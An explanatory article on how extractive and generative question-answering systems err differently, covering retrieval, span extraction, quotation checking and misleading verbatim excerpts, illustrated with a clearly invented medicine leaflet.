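# Extractive and Generative Answers: How Their Errors Differ and What Lets Users Catch Them

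## How the two kinds of answer are produced

Question answering is the task of replying directly to a question in ordinary language, whereas a plain search engine returns a list of documents. Many AI systems search a collection of texts, such as an encyclopedia or a hospital's guidelines, for passages relevant to the question and then answer in one of two ways. An extractive answer contains only text copied word for word from a source, like the highlighted passage that some search engines put above their results. A generative answer contains words that a language model writes, with or without sources in its input, as in ChatGPT and similar assistants.

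An extractive system doesn't invent sentences because it copies them from its sources, but it can copy the wrong sentence or copy the right one without the context that gives it its meaning. A generative system writes its own sentences, which lets it combine sources and fit the reply to the question, but it can also make statements that no source supports. Whether a reader can catch an error depends on the kind of error and on what the system displays beside the answer.

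Extraction became the research standard before generation did. Segal, Efrat and colleagues (2019) noted in *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions* that most datasets and models of the time treated machine reading as selecting one stretch of text. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) presented a system that searched Wikipedia and then wrote its answers. It matched the reference answer on 44.5% of test items from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 41.5% for a leading extractive system. Most assistants now generate their answers, though researchers still build extractive systems for uses where an invented sentence would be harmful.

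An invented leaflet, for a medicine that does not exist, makes the difference concrete:

> **Pellorin 200 mg tablets** (invented example)
>
> For mild to moderate pain. Take one or two tablets every six hours, with food.
>
> Do not take more than six tablets in 24 hours.
>
> Do not take this medicine if you have:
> - a stomach ulcer
> - kidney disease
> - an allergy to any of the ingredients

Someone asks about a medicine, "Can I take it with kidney disease?" A good extractive answer quotes the leaflet: "Do not take this medicine if you have: […] kidney disease". A good generative answer is "No. The leaflet lists kidney disease among the conditions that rule this medicine out." Both are right, but the word "No" appears nowhere in the leaflet. The generative system inferred it from the warning, a step that the extractive answer leaves to the reader.

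### Retrieval

Both kinds of answer depend on retrieval, the search step that finds the passages. Before any question arrives, the system cuts its documents into chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from research papers on language technology. That system cuts the papers along section boundaries, keeps tables whole and puts the section titles at the start of each chunk. Such choices can determine what an answer is able to convey. If a system cut the leaflet between its last heading and the list below it, the chunk containing the list would mention kidney disease without showing whether people who have it should take the medicine or avoid it.

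The system then scores each chunk against the question. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey, describes two main methods. Sparse retrieval (the usual example is the formula BM25) scores the words that the question and chunk share, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the question and each chunk into lists of numbers (vectors), then scores each chunk by the dot product of its vector and the question's. In the system of Lewis and colleagues, the probability of retrieving chunk z for question x is proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)), where d and q are the networks that encode chunks and questions. A question about "renal failure" shares no important word with the leaflet, so sparse retrieval may miss the leaflet, while dense retrieval can place the question's phrase close to the leaflet's. Many systems, including that of Recski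 and colleagues, index their chunks for both methods.

Only the few best-scoring chunks go on to the next step, so an extractive system cannot copy an answer from any other passage. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017), which described an early system of this type, therefore judged the search step by how often the text of a correct answer appeared in the top five pages. This test is generous because the same text can appear without answering the question. For example, "six" appears twice in the Pellorin leaflet, but only one of the two is the daily limit.

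### Extraction: scoring words that are already there

The standard extractive model reads the question and the passage together and gives each word of the passage two scores, one for how well it would serve as the first word of the answer and one for how well it would serve as the last. In the notation of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), word i has a start score sᵢ and word j an end score eⱼ. The model returns the span (i, j) with the highest total

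sᵢ + eⱼ, subject to i ≤ j.

Segal and colleagues write the same rule as the probability that i is the start times the probability that j is the end. The two versions pick the same span, because turning scores into probabilities means exponentiating each word's score and dividing the result by the same total, which does not change the ranking. Developers train the model on questions with known answers, adjusting it to raise the probability of the correct start and end.

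The condition i ≤ j rules out spans that would end before they start. Suppose the question is "What is the most I can take in a day?" and the passage is the leaflet's two sentences on dosage. In this made-up example, the highest start scores are 5.0 for the "six" of "six tablets" and 3.0 for "one". The highest end scores are 4.8 for the "tablets" of "one or two tablets" and 4.5 for the "tablets" of "six tablets". All other words score far lower. The best start and best end add up to 9.8, but that answer would begin in the second sentence and end in the first. Among the spans that meet the condition, "six tablets" scores highest at 9.5, followed by "one or two tablets" at 7.8. Many models also score the option of giving no answer, and return a span only if its score exceeds that option's by a set margin.

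An extractive model can only return a continuous span of words from the passage. A 60-word passage contains 1,830 such spans.

No single span works for the kidney question, because the heading and the words "kidney disease" are not adjacent and any span that includes both also includes the stomach ulcer. Segal and colleagues addressed cases like this with a model that labels each word as inside or outside the answer, so an answer can have several separate pieces. On questions with multi-part answers from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, the labelling model got 56.8% exactly right, while the single-span model got none because it can return only one span. The labelling model also did slightly better on questions with one-span answers (82.1% against 81.5%).

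They also had to work with a dataset that recorded each answer's text but not its position. One of their examples asks who received over 50% of the vote in a county, and the passage names Barack Obama twice, once with 48.4% and once with 50.5%. Only the second mention is evidence for the answer. Because the dataset didn't identify the right mention, they trained the model to accept every labelling that marked the right strings at least once. A model trained this way can return the right words from the wrong place, which matters for anyone who checks sources.

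The same approach works on whole sentences. *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (Liu and Lapata, 2019) defines extractive summarisation as labelling each sentence in a document 1 if it belongs in the summary and 0 if it does not. In practice, their system ranked the sentences by score and kept the top three, skipping any that repeated a three-word sequence already in the summary. The training labels came from an algorithm that picked the sentences whose wording overlapped most with a summary by a human writer. The human writers also used their own wording, and between 52% and 83% of the two-word sequences in their summaries, depending on the news collection, did not occur in the article.

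Recski and colleagues recently measured how hard the selection step is. Their classifier takes a question and a chunk of text, marks each token (a word or piece of a word) as evidence or not, and returns the marked stretches verbatim. About 65% of the words it returned were in the evidence that researchers had highlighted by hand, so roughly a third were copied exactly but were not words the annotators wanted. It found about 45% of the highlighted words. Its combined score of 53.6 out of 100 was the best of the systems compared, which included much larger language models instructed to copy out the evidence. The test was small, with 20 queries and 100 chunks, and Recski and colleagues did the highlighting themselves. They describe the task as subjective, and some of the shortfall is probably disagreement about where evidence begins and ends.

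### Generation: writing one word at a time

Extractive and generative methods differ in their output, but the part of the model that processes the input can be nearly identical. In *Choose Your QA Model Wisely*, Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) kept only that part of T5, a model built to generate text, and found that it made a strong extractive model.

A generative model produces its answer token by token. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question, the passages and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a complete answer y = (y₁, …, yₙ) is the product of these steps:

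p(y | question, passages) = p(y₁ | question, passages) × p(y₂ | question, passages, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | question, passages, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Lewis and colleagues computed this product separately for each retrieved chunk, then averaged the results, weighting each chunk by its retrieval probability. They also tried averaging at each token, which lets one sentence draw on several chunks. A simpler method, now common, is to put all the chunks in the model's input at once.

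The vertical bar in the formula means "given". The probabilities depend on the passages, but y does not necessarily follow from them. Every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability at every step, so after "Do not take more than" the model can write "eight" as well as "six". A good model makes "six" far more likely, but the formula includes no check of the finished sentence against the leaflet, and contradicting the leaflet does not reduce any term to zero.

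Developers can add a constraint that makes a generative model copy its source exactly. The system in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a copying mode that blocks any token that would break an exact match with a retrieved passage. Ordinary generation has no such block. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that generative models also lack a built-in way to point to parts of their input, unlike models that label each input word. A chatbot generates the words it puts in quotation marks by the same process as the rest of its reply.

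What the model learned in training also affects the probability of every word it writes, alongside the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues observed this when their system wrote a clue about Ernest Hemingway. A retrieved chunk that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the word "Sun", but after that word, the influence of any particular chunk faded. The same generator could finish the title with no retrieved text. This kind of memory is often useful. On Natural Questions, the system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, while an extractive system would score zero. However, a reader would not find those answers in the retrieved documents.

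When a model's memory and the passage disagree, the model may follow either one, and small changes in the setting can affect which. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models short news-style passages that each contained a planted false answer. Some questions were about events from before the models' training ended, which the models could often answer correctly without help. On these, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer 42.7% of the time when allowed to use its own knowledge, and 74.8% of the time when told to check the same passages and treat them as the main basis for its answer. On events from after its training ended, the instruction hardly mattered (92.0% and 91.2%), because the model had almost no memory of them to set against the passage. A language model wrote the passages and graded the replies, with no human check, so the exact rates deserve some caution, but the gap between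 42.7% and 74.8% is too wide for grading error to explain.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found higher rates of agreement with the supplied text and a similar sensitivity. The study used 450 questions on stable facts, such as who directed a given film, and put one confident false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first committed to their own answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models resisted the false sentence more often on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. So recent models follow the supplied text most of the time, at least when it is short and assertive and nothing prompts them to recall a competing answer. This is a strong tendency produced by training, not a hard limit like the one on an extractive model, and it can weaken without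 any visible change in the answer.

### Five degrees of rewording

Several forms of answer fall between a pasted snippet and a free composition. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, define five degrees by the logical relation between a sentence of the answer and the source text it cites. Earlier measures of rewording counted shared word sequences, which shows how much the wording changed but not whether the meaning did. The key relation in the new definitions is entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

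In the table, u stands for a unit of the answer, usually a sentence, and Q for the quotes that unit cites. All the examples cite the leaflet's complete list of conditions.

| Degree | Relation of sentence to source | Example from the invented leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | u is the quote itself | Do not take this medicine if you have: a stomach ulcer; kidney disease; an allergy to any of the ingredients |
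| Quoted | Q and u entail each other, and quotation marks set off the copied words | "Do not take this medicine if you have" any one of these: "a stomach ulcer", "kidney disease", "an allergy to any of the ingredients". |
| Paraphrased | Q and u entail each other | People with a stomach ulcer, kidney disease or an allergy to an ingredient should not use this medicine. |
| Entailed | Q entails u, but u may leave things out | No, people with kidney disease should not use it. |
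| Abstractive | Q entails the claims in u that carry a citation; u may make other claims | No, people with kidney disease should not use it, because it reduces blood flow to the kidneys. |

The entailed degree is the first that can give a plain "No". A paraphrase has to keep everything in the cited text, so it must mention the ulcer and the allergy, which the user didn't ask about. An entailed sentence can also draw a conclusion that no single source states. In one example from Worledge and colleagues, a user asks whether two films had directors from the same country. The first director is Argentine according to one source and the second is British according to another, so the entailed answer is "No".

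The last row shows where unsupported claims enter an answer. The leaflet gives no reason for its warning, so nothing in it supports the words about blood flow, which appear in the same sentence as a claim the leaflet fully supports.

These definitions describe sentences, not the systems that write them. A model instructed to stay at the entailed degree will sometimes go beyond it. A quote must also keep the meaning it has in its original context, so a sentence that quotes "kidney disease" accurately but reverses its meaning does not count as quoted. For a person checking an answer, the important distinction is between the quoted and paraphrased degrees. Up to the quoted degree, the reader only has to find the words in the source and make sure that the surrounding text does not change their meaning. From the paraphrased degree on, the reader must also judge whether the new wording means the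 same as the old. Worledge and colleagues had people rate and check answers at each degree, and timed how much longer this takes.

### Copied, faithful and true

Being quoted, matching the source and being correct are separate properties of an AI answer, and an answer can have any of them without the others. Discussions of AI answers often treat all three as one form of reassurance.

A computer can check whether a text is copied by comparing its characters with those of the source. An answer is faithful if it conveys the same meaning as the source, whether or not it is copied. The generative answer about Pellorin is faithful, though mostly not copied. The fragment "take this medicine if you have: […] kidney disease" is copied but not faithful, because it leaves out the words "Do not".

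Some question-answering tests intended to measure correctness measure copying instead. *SAGE-QA* (2026) discusses a case from SQuAD 2.0, a widely used collection of questions on Wikipedia passages. The question asks for an example of a problem about routes. A model gives the right example, a round trip of limited length through every site in Milan, but words it slightly differently from the reference answers. Its reply scores zero under exact match, which gives credit only for identical text.

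An answer can be copied exactly from its source, or be faithful to it, and still be false. If a misprint had turned the leaflet's "six tablets" into "sixteen tablets", an extractive system would copy the wrong limit, and a faithful generative answer would repeat it in different words. A model that ignored the leaflet and wrote "six" from memory would be correct but unfaithful. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. They point out that a statement the source can neither confirm nor refute may still be true. Some of the work they survey instead counts an answer as factual if it agrees with the source text, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness.

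The choice of which property to measure can reverse a result. Lai and Huang judge replies against the true answer, so they mark a model wrong when it repeats a false passage. The same reply would pass a task in FaithEval, a 2025 benchmark they discuss, because that task rewards a model for sticking to a passage even where the passage contradicts known facts.

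## What a guarantee of word-for-word copying covers

Recski and colleagues put the words "hallucination-free" in the title of their paper on extractive answers. Their claim, like similar claims for other extractive systems, rests on a property narrow enough to write in one line. If an answer consists of units u₁, …, uₙ (usually sentences or shorter stretches of text) and D is the collection of stored sources, then

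for every uᵢ there are a source d in D and positions a ≤ b such that uᵢ = d[a…b],

where d[a…b] means the characters of d from position a to position b. In programmers' terms, every unit is a substring of a stored source.

The condition applies to each unit separately and doesn't limit how units are combined, so it means little when the units are short. The Pellorin leaflet contains the fragments "take", "six tablets" and "every six hours". A system that copied all three in that order would recommend 24 tablets a day, four times the limit. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports a similar error in a test of NEST, a system that pastes in fragments of retrieved text mainly to write faster. When asked how many planes had flown commercially in breach of safety rules, NEST gave the wrong number, and it had copied only a single digit of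 that number. With the same underlying language model, at least 97.9% of the fragments NEST copied were exact substrings of the retrieved passages on every dataset.

### Copying by position

A system can guarantee word-for-word copying by having the model return only positions in the source and using ordinary code to copy the text between them. Even if the model chooses the positions badly, it cannot produce a sentence that isn't in the source.

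The guarantee holds only if the code copies the stored characters themselves. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction* includes a small position-predicting model for comparison, and on average 99.4% of that model's answers were exact substrings. The others differed because the software rebuilt the text from tokens, which altered some spacing and punctuation.

The classifier of Recski and colleagues converts its marked tokens into character positions, then drops any span shorter than 10 characters and joins neighbouring spans at most 20 characters apart. Both rules preserve the guarantee but change what the reader sees. Joining adds words that the classifier had rejected, and the length rule could remove a complete answer that is only a number.

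VerbatimRAG, the framework behind that classifier, can also surround copied text with generated text. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a version for questions about patients' records. An extractor selects sentences, a language model drafts a template to suit the question, and the program inserts the sentences unchanged. The guarantee covers the inserted sentences but not the template. If a model drafted the line "You can take Pellorin if you have:" and the program inserted the leaflet's list of conditions that make the drug unsafe, the answer would be dangerous even though every copied word was exact.

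### Asking a language model to quote

A language model told to quote still generates the quotation, so it can alter the words or invent them. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering*, gave a generative model 100 retrieved passages for each question. On Natural Questions, 6.2% of its answers did not appear word for word in any of those passages, and on TriviaQA, 11.2% did not. One answer was "guitar-electric transmission", where the passage had "turbo-electric transmission". Another gave the number of Cracker Barrel restaurants in the United States as 639, which was the answer to that question in the model's training data. The retrieved passage, from a newer copy of Wikipedia, had 645.

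Xu and colleagues also found a way to get copied answers from the same model. As it writes each token, a model of this type gives every token in the passages a cross-attention weight, which sets how much that token influences the next word. They started the copied span at the position with the highest weight during the first answer token and ended it at the position with the highest weight during the last, within a maximum length. They used this span only when the model's written answer did not appear in the passages. For their best model, trained on both tasks at once, this fallback raised accuracy from 59.2% to 59.6% on Natural Questions and from 80.0% to 80.5% on TriviaQA, counting only questions whose passages contained a correct answer.

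They also tried deleting the uncopied answers without replacing them, which lowered the score by 0.3 percentage points on Natural Questions and 3.4 on TriviaQA. Deleting an answer lowers the score only if the answer was right, so these drops show how often uncopied answers were correct. This was fairly common on trivia questions, probably because many answers have several acceptable forms. A failed match is therefore a reason to check an answer, but doesn't prove it wrong.

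Part of the problem in models of that generation was how software split text into tokens. Sun, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Consistency Matters for Generative Models on Extractive NLP Tasks*, noticed that it often split the same text differently in the passage and in the training answer. For example, "1912" was one token with a space before it but two, "19" and "12", without the space. For BART, the model family that Xu and colleagues used, such mismatches affected 96.1% of the training examples from SQuAD. The model had to learn to convert one token sequence into another instead of simply copying. When Sun and colleagues took the training answer's tokens directly from the passage, the trained model gave fewer answers that were absent from the text.

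Recent models misquote much less when they are given the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 language models 222 questions with sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash quoted correctly in 100.0% of their citations, and nine other models did so in at least 94%. The three weakest were GLM-4.7 Flash (78.8%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (69.0%) and GPT-4.1 mini (66.2%). The conditions were favourable because a language model had written the questions from the guidelines. These measured rates could also change with a different model or a messier source, whereas the guarantee of a position-based system holds for any input.

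Consumer assistants, which find their own sources on the web, did considerably worse in mid-2025. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed the free versions of four assistants. They found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of the 1,053 responses that contained any, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. Some of these quotations were invented and others were reworded. A union leader had said that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The meaning hardly changed, which makes this kind of error difficult to notice without opening the source.

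Some of the best-documented fabricated quotations come from court filings, because judges look up the quotations. The California Court of Appeal published its opinion in *Noland v. Land* (2025), a routine employment dispute, because nearly all the legal quotations in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated (21 of 23, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). The plaintiff's lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his draft. *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, by James Mixon, a managing attorney at the court, reports that the lawyer then ran the brief through Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the false quotations remained. The opposing side did not report them and apparently learned of them from the court's order. A text search of the cited cases would have exposed all 21 without any AI.

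### Searching for the quotation in the source

That search is string matching, the standard way to fix generated quotations. A program looks for each quotation in the source and removes or flags any it cannot find. The quotations it finds meet the substring condition, whichever model wrote them. A strict search rejects quotations that most readers would accept, but loosening the rule in any way lets some bad ones through.

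Zhang and colleagues accept three grades of match. An exact match is identical character for character. A normalised match is identical after the program ignores capitals, converts curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones, collapses spaces, and strips out reference numbers, bullets and table markup. An elided match contains an ellipsis, and the pieces on either side must occur in the source in the same order. The choice of rule affects the result a good deal for some models. Only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's citations matched exactly, and another 23.9% matched after normalisation.

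The elided grade is the riskiest. The program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters if at least two longer ones remain, so it would accept this invented quotation from the Pellorin leaflet: "Do not take more than … eight … tablets in 24 hours". It would also accept "take this medicine if you have: … kidney disease", which omits the words "Do not". Few real citations depended on this rule (7.3% for GPT-4.1 mini and almost none for most of the others), so a cautious developer could drop it and lose few citations.

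A word-for-word match also guarantees a faithful quotation only if the stored text is the same as the original document. Recski and colleagues converted 114,475 research papers from PDF, and their software replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders. A sentence that contained such a formula would reach the reader with the formula missing, even if the system copied the stored text perfectly. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o transcribe the figures and tables in their guidelines. Their test therefore counts a quotation from a table as "verbatim" if it matches GPT-4o's transcription, even where the transcription is wrong.

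A quotation can also be real and carry the wrong citation. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether language models detect when a legal citation points to the wrong page. In the hard examples, the wrong page came from the same court case, so its subject was similar. GPT-5 accepted some of these citations. In 92% of its errors on passages with a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page. A plain text search of that page would have caught these errors, but a search of the whole collection would have missed them because the words do occur on another page. The program therefore has to search the cited page, as Zhang and colleagues do.

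Even then, the match covers only the words, not who said them. The EBU and BBC describe a ChatGPT answer that credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The speaker was his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, as the cited article correctly reported. A string search would find the phrase in the article, so the misattributed quotation would pass the check.

### Blocking misquotation while the model writes

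*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction* prevents misquotation at the moment of writing, with a method called Constrained Hybrid Decoding. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket, which marks the start of a quotation. From then on, the program keeps track of S, the sequence of tokens since the bracket. Before each new token it finds the set F of all tokens v for which S followed by v occurs as an unbroken stretch of at least one retrieved passage. It then adjusts the model's score l(v) for every token in the vocabulary:

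l′(v) = l(v) if v is in F or is the closing bracket, and l′(v) = −∞ otherwise.

A score of −∞ becomes a probability of zero. The program finds F quickly by building a suffix tree, which indexes the text from every position in each passage to the end of that passage. After the model writes the closing bracket, it can write freely again.

If each word of the Pellorin leaflet is one token, then after "[Do not take" the set F contains "more" and "this", because the leaflet continues the phrase in those two ways. After "[Do not take more than", F contains only "six", so the model can write "six" or close the bracket but cannot write "eight".

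The tests used three small open models. When a prompt told them to put quotations in brackets without enforcing this, between 37.1% and 96.4% of the bracketed texts were in the passages, depending on the model and the dataset. With the constraint, the range was 98.1% to 100%. The remaining failures seem to come from tokens that combine the bracket with the next letter, such as "[S", which the program did not recognise as the start of a quotation. The guarantee also does not apply when the model states evidence without opening a bracket. The method is also slower. On the dataset with the longest passages, answers took over six seconds, compared with about two without the constraint.

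The constraint improved the choice of quotation much less. On questions about aviation and space, it raised the share of genuine quotations by Mistral Nemo, one of the three models, from 76.3% to 98.3%, but the share that exactly matched the reference answer stayed at about 37%. On a set of medical questions, the model's share of exact matches rose from 30.9% to 41.5%. Mistral Nemo had often misquoted on those questions, so the constraint had more wording to correct.

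### Choosing what to copy

A program can check whether a string occurs in a document, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a passage answers a question. A model has to estimate that, and its estimate will sometimes be wrong.

The 20-query benchmark of Recski and colleagues measures that judgement. It has 100 chunks of text, five for each query. The researchers marked 47 chunks as relevant and highlighted 78 stretches of evidence in them. The other 53 contained nothing relevant, so a system should return nothing from them. In the table, precision is the share of returned words that the researchers had highlighted, recall is the share of highlighted words that the system returned, and F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

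| System | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of Recski and colleagues | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5, the strongest language model | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Mistral Small, prompt asking for whole passages | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| Provence, a tool that removes irrelevant sentences | 27.6 | 45.7 | 34.4 |
| Zilliz, a highlighting tool | 47.0 | 22.1 | 30.1 |

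The language models found more of the evidence but also returned more irrelevant text. Recski and colleagues report how often two of the systems returned nothing, though they do not break the errors down by relevant and irrelevant chunks. Mistral Small with the whole-passage prompt returned nothing for 35 of the 100 chunks. Only 47 chunks were relevant, so at least 18 of the 65 it copied from were irrelevant. The classifier returned nothing for 60 chunks. Only 53 were irrelevant, so it missed at least seven relevant ones, and more if it also extracted text from irrelevant ones.

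One query was for the number of downsampled training examples in hate-speech detection, meaning the examples left after researchers removed some from an over-represented category. A retrieved section described a hate-speech dataset in detail but never mentioned downsampling. The classifier and several other systems correctly returned nothing. Four systems copied tables of dataset sizes or text about merging labels. They copied the numbers accurately, but none of those numbers answered the query.

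The classifier marks a token as evidence when its estimated probability of being evidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of tokens wrongly marked as evidence, but more evidence is missed. An increase from 0.2 to 0.5 raised precision from 65.4% to 70.1% and reduced recall from 45.4% to 38.0%.

The test used only 20 queries, so the classifier's five-point lead over GLM-5 could easily shrink or disappear on another sample. The researchers, who work on language technology, also judged material outside their specialities. For a query about a parsing algorithm, none of the five retrieved chunks came from the paper the query was based on. The researchers still judged two of them relevant, highlighting a single sentence in one and about three quarters of the text in the other. The test is stronger evidence that selection is hard than that any system is better than another.

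Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in models that quote almost perfectly. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its 658 claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims, as judged by a language model that agreed closely with two human annotators. In one answer, Claude advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce a pregnant patient's risk of preeclampsia. The quotation included the aspirin recommendation but not when to start. A further search of the same guideline sections found the missing support for another 316 claims, bringing the share with full support to 85.1%. For these claims, the model had quoted too little of the evidence or the wrong part. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to require a quotation for every point in a claim, most models improved, but their quotations still left many claims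 without full support.

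## How an accurate quotation can mislead

The case for extractive answers often comes down to a short argument:

1. Every word of the answer is in the source.
2. The source supports whatever is in it.
3. Therefore the source supports every answer.

Recski and colleagues reason in roughly this way when they say that extraction makes question answering free of hallucinations. But they also define hallucinations to include irrelevant output, and by that definition the irrelevant tables that some systems copied in reply to the query about downsampling were hallucinations.

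The argument fails at premise 2 because "in the source" changes meaning. In premise 1 it means that the words occur in the document, which a text search can confirm. Premise 2 holds only for statements the document's author asserts, and documents contain many words that their authors don't assert. A unit u can therefore be identical to d[a…b], a stretch of the source d, without d entailing u.

A second page of the invented leaflet contains several examples:

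> **More about Pellorin (invented example).** Do not take Pellorin during pregnancy. Doctors usually prescribe Tamorel instead. It is safe for pregnant women. Can children take Pellorin? No. You may have read that Pellorin is safe with alcohol. That is false. Take Pellorin with food to protect your stomach. Drink plenty of water to protect your kidneys. Pellorin is not suitable for most people over 75. However, a doctor may prescribe one tablet a day. Pain eased within an hour for 80 of the 100 people who took Pellorin in a trial. It also eased for 78 of the 100 who took a dummy tablet. One patient told the researchers, "Pellorin cured my arthritis."

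An extractive system could copy any of the strings in the middle column below, and all of them would pass the strictest string match.

| Kind of text | Copied words | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Negated list | "take this medicine if you have: […] kidney disease" | The words "Do not" |
| Question | "children take Pellorin" | The question form, and the answer "No" |
| Rejected claim | "Pellorin is safe with alcohol" | The next sentence, which rejects the claim |
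| Another person's words | "Pellorin cured my arthritis" | The fact that this is one patient's opinion |
| Instruction with a condition elsewhere | "Take one or two tablets every six hours" | The restriction for people over 75, on the other page |

*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous* (2025) classifies the difficulties people have when judging whether a summary is faithful. It calls the removal of crucial context "decontextualization" and has a separate category for fragments and other text that makes no clear assertion. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Featured Snippets Go Wrong, Consider Using data-nosnippet* (2023) describes an example of such text. Google had put the heading "Advertisement" on an excerpt that was not an advertisement, because its software had copied the word from the web page.

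### Lost references and broken connections

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often extractive summaries go wrong. They collected summaries of 100 news articles from each of 16 extractive systems, 1,600 summaries in all. The systems copied whole sentences or parts of sentences and kept them in their original order. Two people from a team of four annotators, two of whom also wrote the paper, labelled each summary separately and then settled their differences. The annotators found it harder to agree on whether a summary was misleading in some general way, so the researchers counted such a summary only if both annotators thought it misleading. This was true of 79 of the 149 summaries that at least one annotator had marked.

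Of the extractive summaries examined, 484 (30.3%) had at least one problem. The problems came from separating sentences from the text around them or placing them next to different sentences. Wrong names and wrong actions, the most common errors in generated summaries, cannot arise inside a copied sentence.

Most of the paper's examples come from an article about Mount Everest. Climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash on the mountain, and a team from the Indian army plans to collect some of it. The article also mentions that more than 200 people have died attempting the climb.

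| Problem | Share of summaries | Example from the news articles | Example from the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference: a word such as "it" or "that" now refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | "That's why" the army team is going follows a sentence about climbers who fail to reach the top, not the one about trash | "Pellorin 200 mg tablets […] It is safe for pregnant women", where "It" was Tamorel |
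| Incomplete coreference: such a word has nothing clear to refer to | 15.4% | The summary opens with "That's why", and no reason comes before it | "It is safe for pregnant women", alone |
| Incorrect discourse: two pieces of text form a false connection | 1.1% | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs on into "to clean up the trash" | "Take Pellorin […] to protect your kidneys" |
| Incomplete discourse: one half of a connection is missing | 10.7% | The summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" | "However, a doctor may prescribe one tablet a day", alone |
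| Other misleading information, such as a biased selection | 4.9% | No Everest example. In a report on a steak-eating contest, the selection suggests that a team of athletes won, when a 124-pound woman beat them | The trial result for Pellorin without the result for the dummy tablet |

CNN wrote that, according to early news reports, the Busby sisters were the first all-female quintuplets born in the United States. The next sentences corrected this, because another set was born in 1959. One system's summary copied only "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". Zhang, Wan and Bansal classed this as incomplete discourse and pointed to the missing country. The summary also left out the attribution to early reports and the correction, so it presented a rejected claim as news.

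The 30.3% figure counts ambiguous summaries as well as false ones. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse give a summary a meaning that the article does not support, and they affected at most 81 summaries, about 5%. The other 403 or more had only gaps or a misleading selection. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite an earlier finding that about 30% of generated summaries from the same news collection contained something the source did not support. Extractive summaries did much better on that narrower measure, although the two studies used different systems and annotators.

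Unlike a summary, an answer is read alongside a question, which can make an ambiguous quotation false. Someone who asks "Is Pellorin safe in pregnancy?" and gets "It is safe for pregnant women" will naturally take "It" to mean Pellorin, even if the word referred to another drug in the source. The study did not test answers, so it cannot show how often this happens. Worledge and colleagues found a low rate of context errors in their own study.

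The safest of the 16 systems copied the first three sentences of each article. It averaged 0.05 types of problem per summary, because the opening sentences of a news article usually follow on from one another. Two reference methods, which select the text that overlaps most with a human-written summary, did worst. The one that copied whole sentences averaged 0.63, and the one that copied parts of sentences averaged 1.04. Liu and Lapata made their training labels in a similar way, so developers may have been teaching extractive systems to imitate misleading selections.

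These systems are old, and none uses a current language model to choose the text. A better model would probably leave fewer pronouns without a clear referent. The rates also come from news, where writers often refer back to earlier sentences. The researchers did check 23 summaries of medical papers, made by the whole-sentence reference method, and found nine coreference or discourse errors.

Automatic checks mostly missed the problems. Zhang, Wan and Bansal correlated five existing measures with the number of problem types that annotators had found in each summary, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. ROUGE, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, scored −0.04. Three measures designed to detect unfaithful summaries scored 0.05 (DAE), 0.11 (FactCC) and 0.17 (QuestEval). BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, scored highest at 0.37.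 FactCC's developers had trained it on examples that always treated a sentence from the source as faithful, which in effect built premise 2 into the checker.

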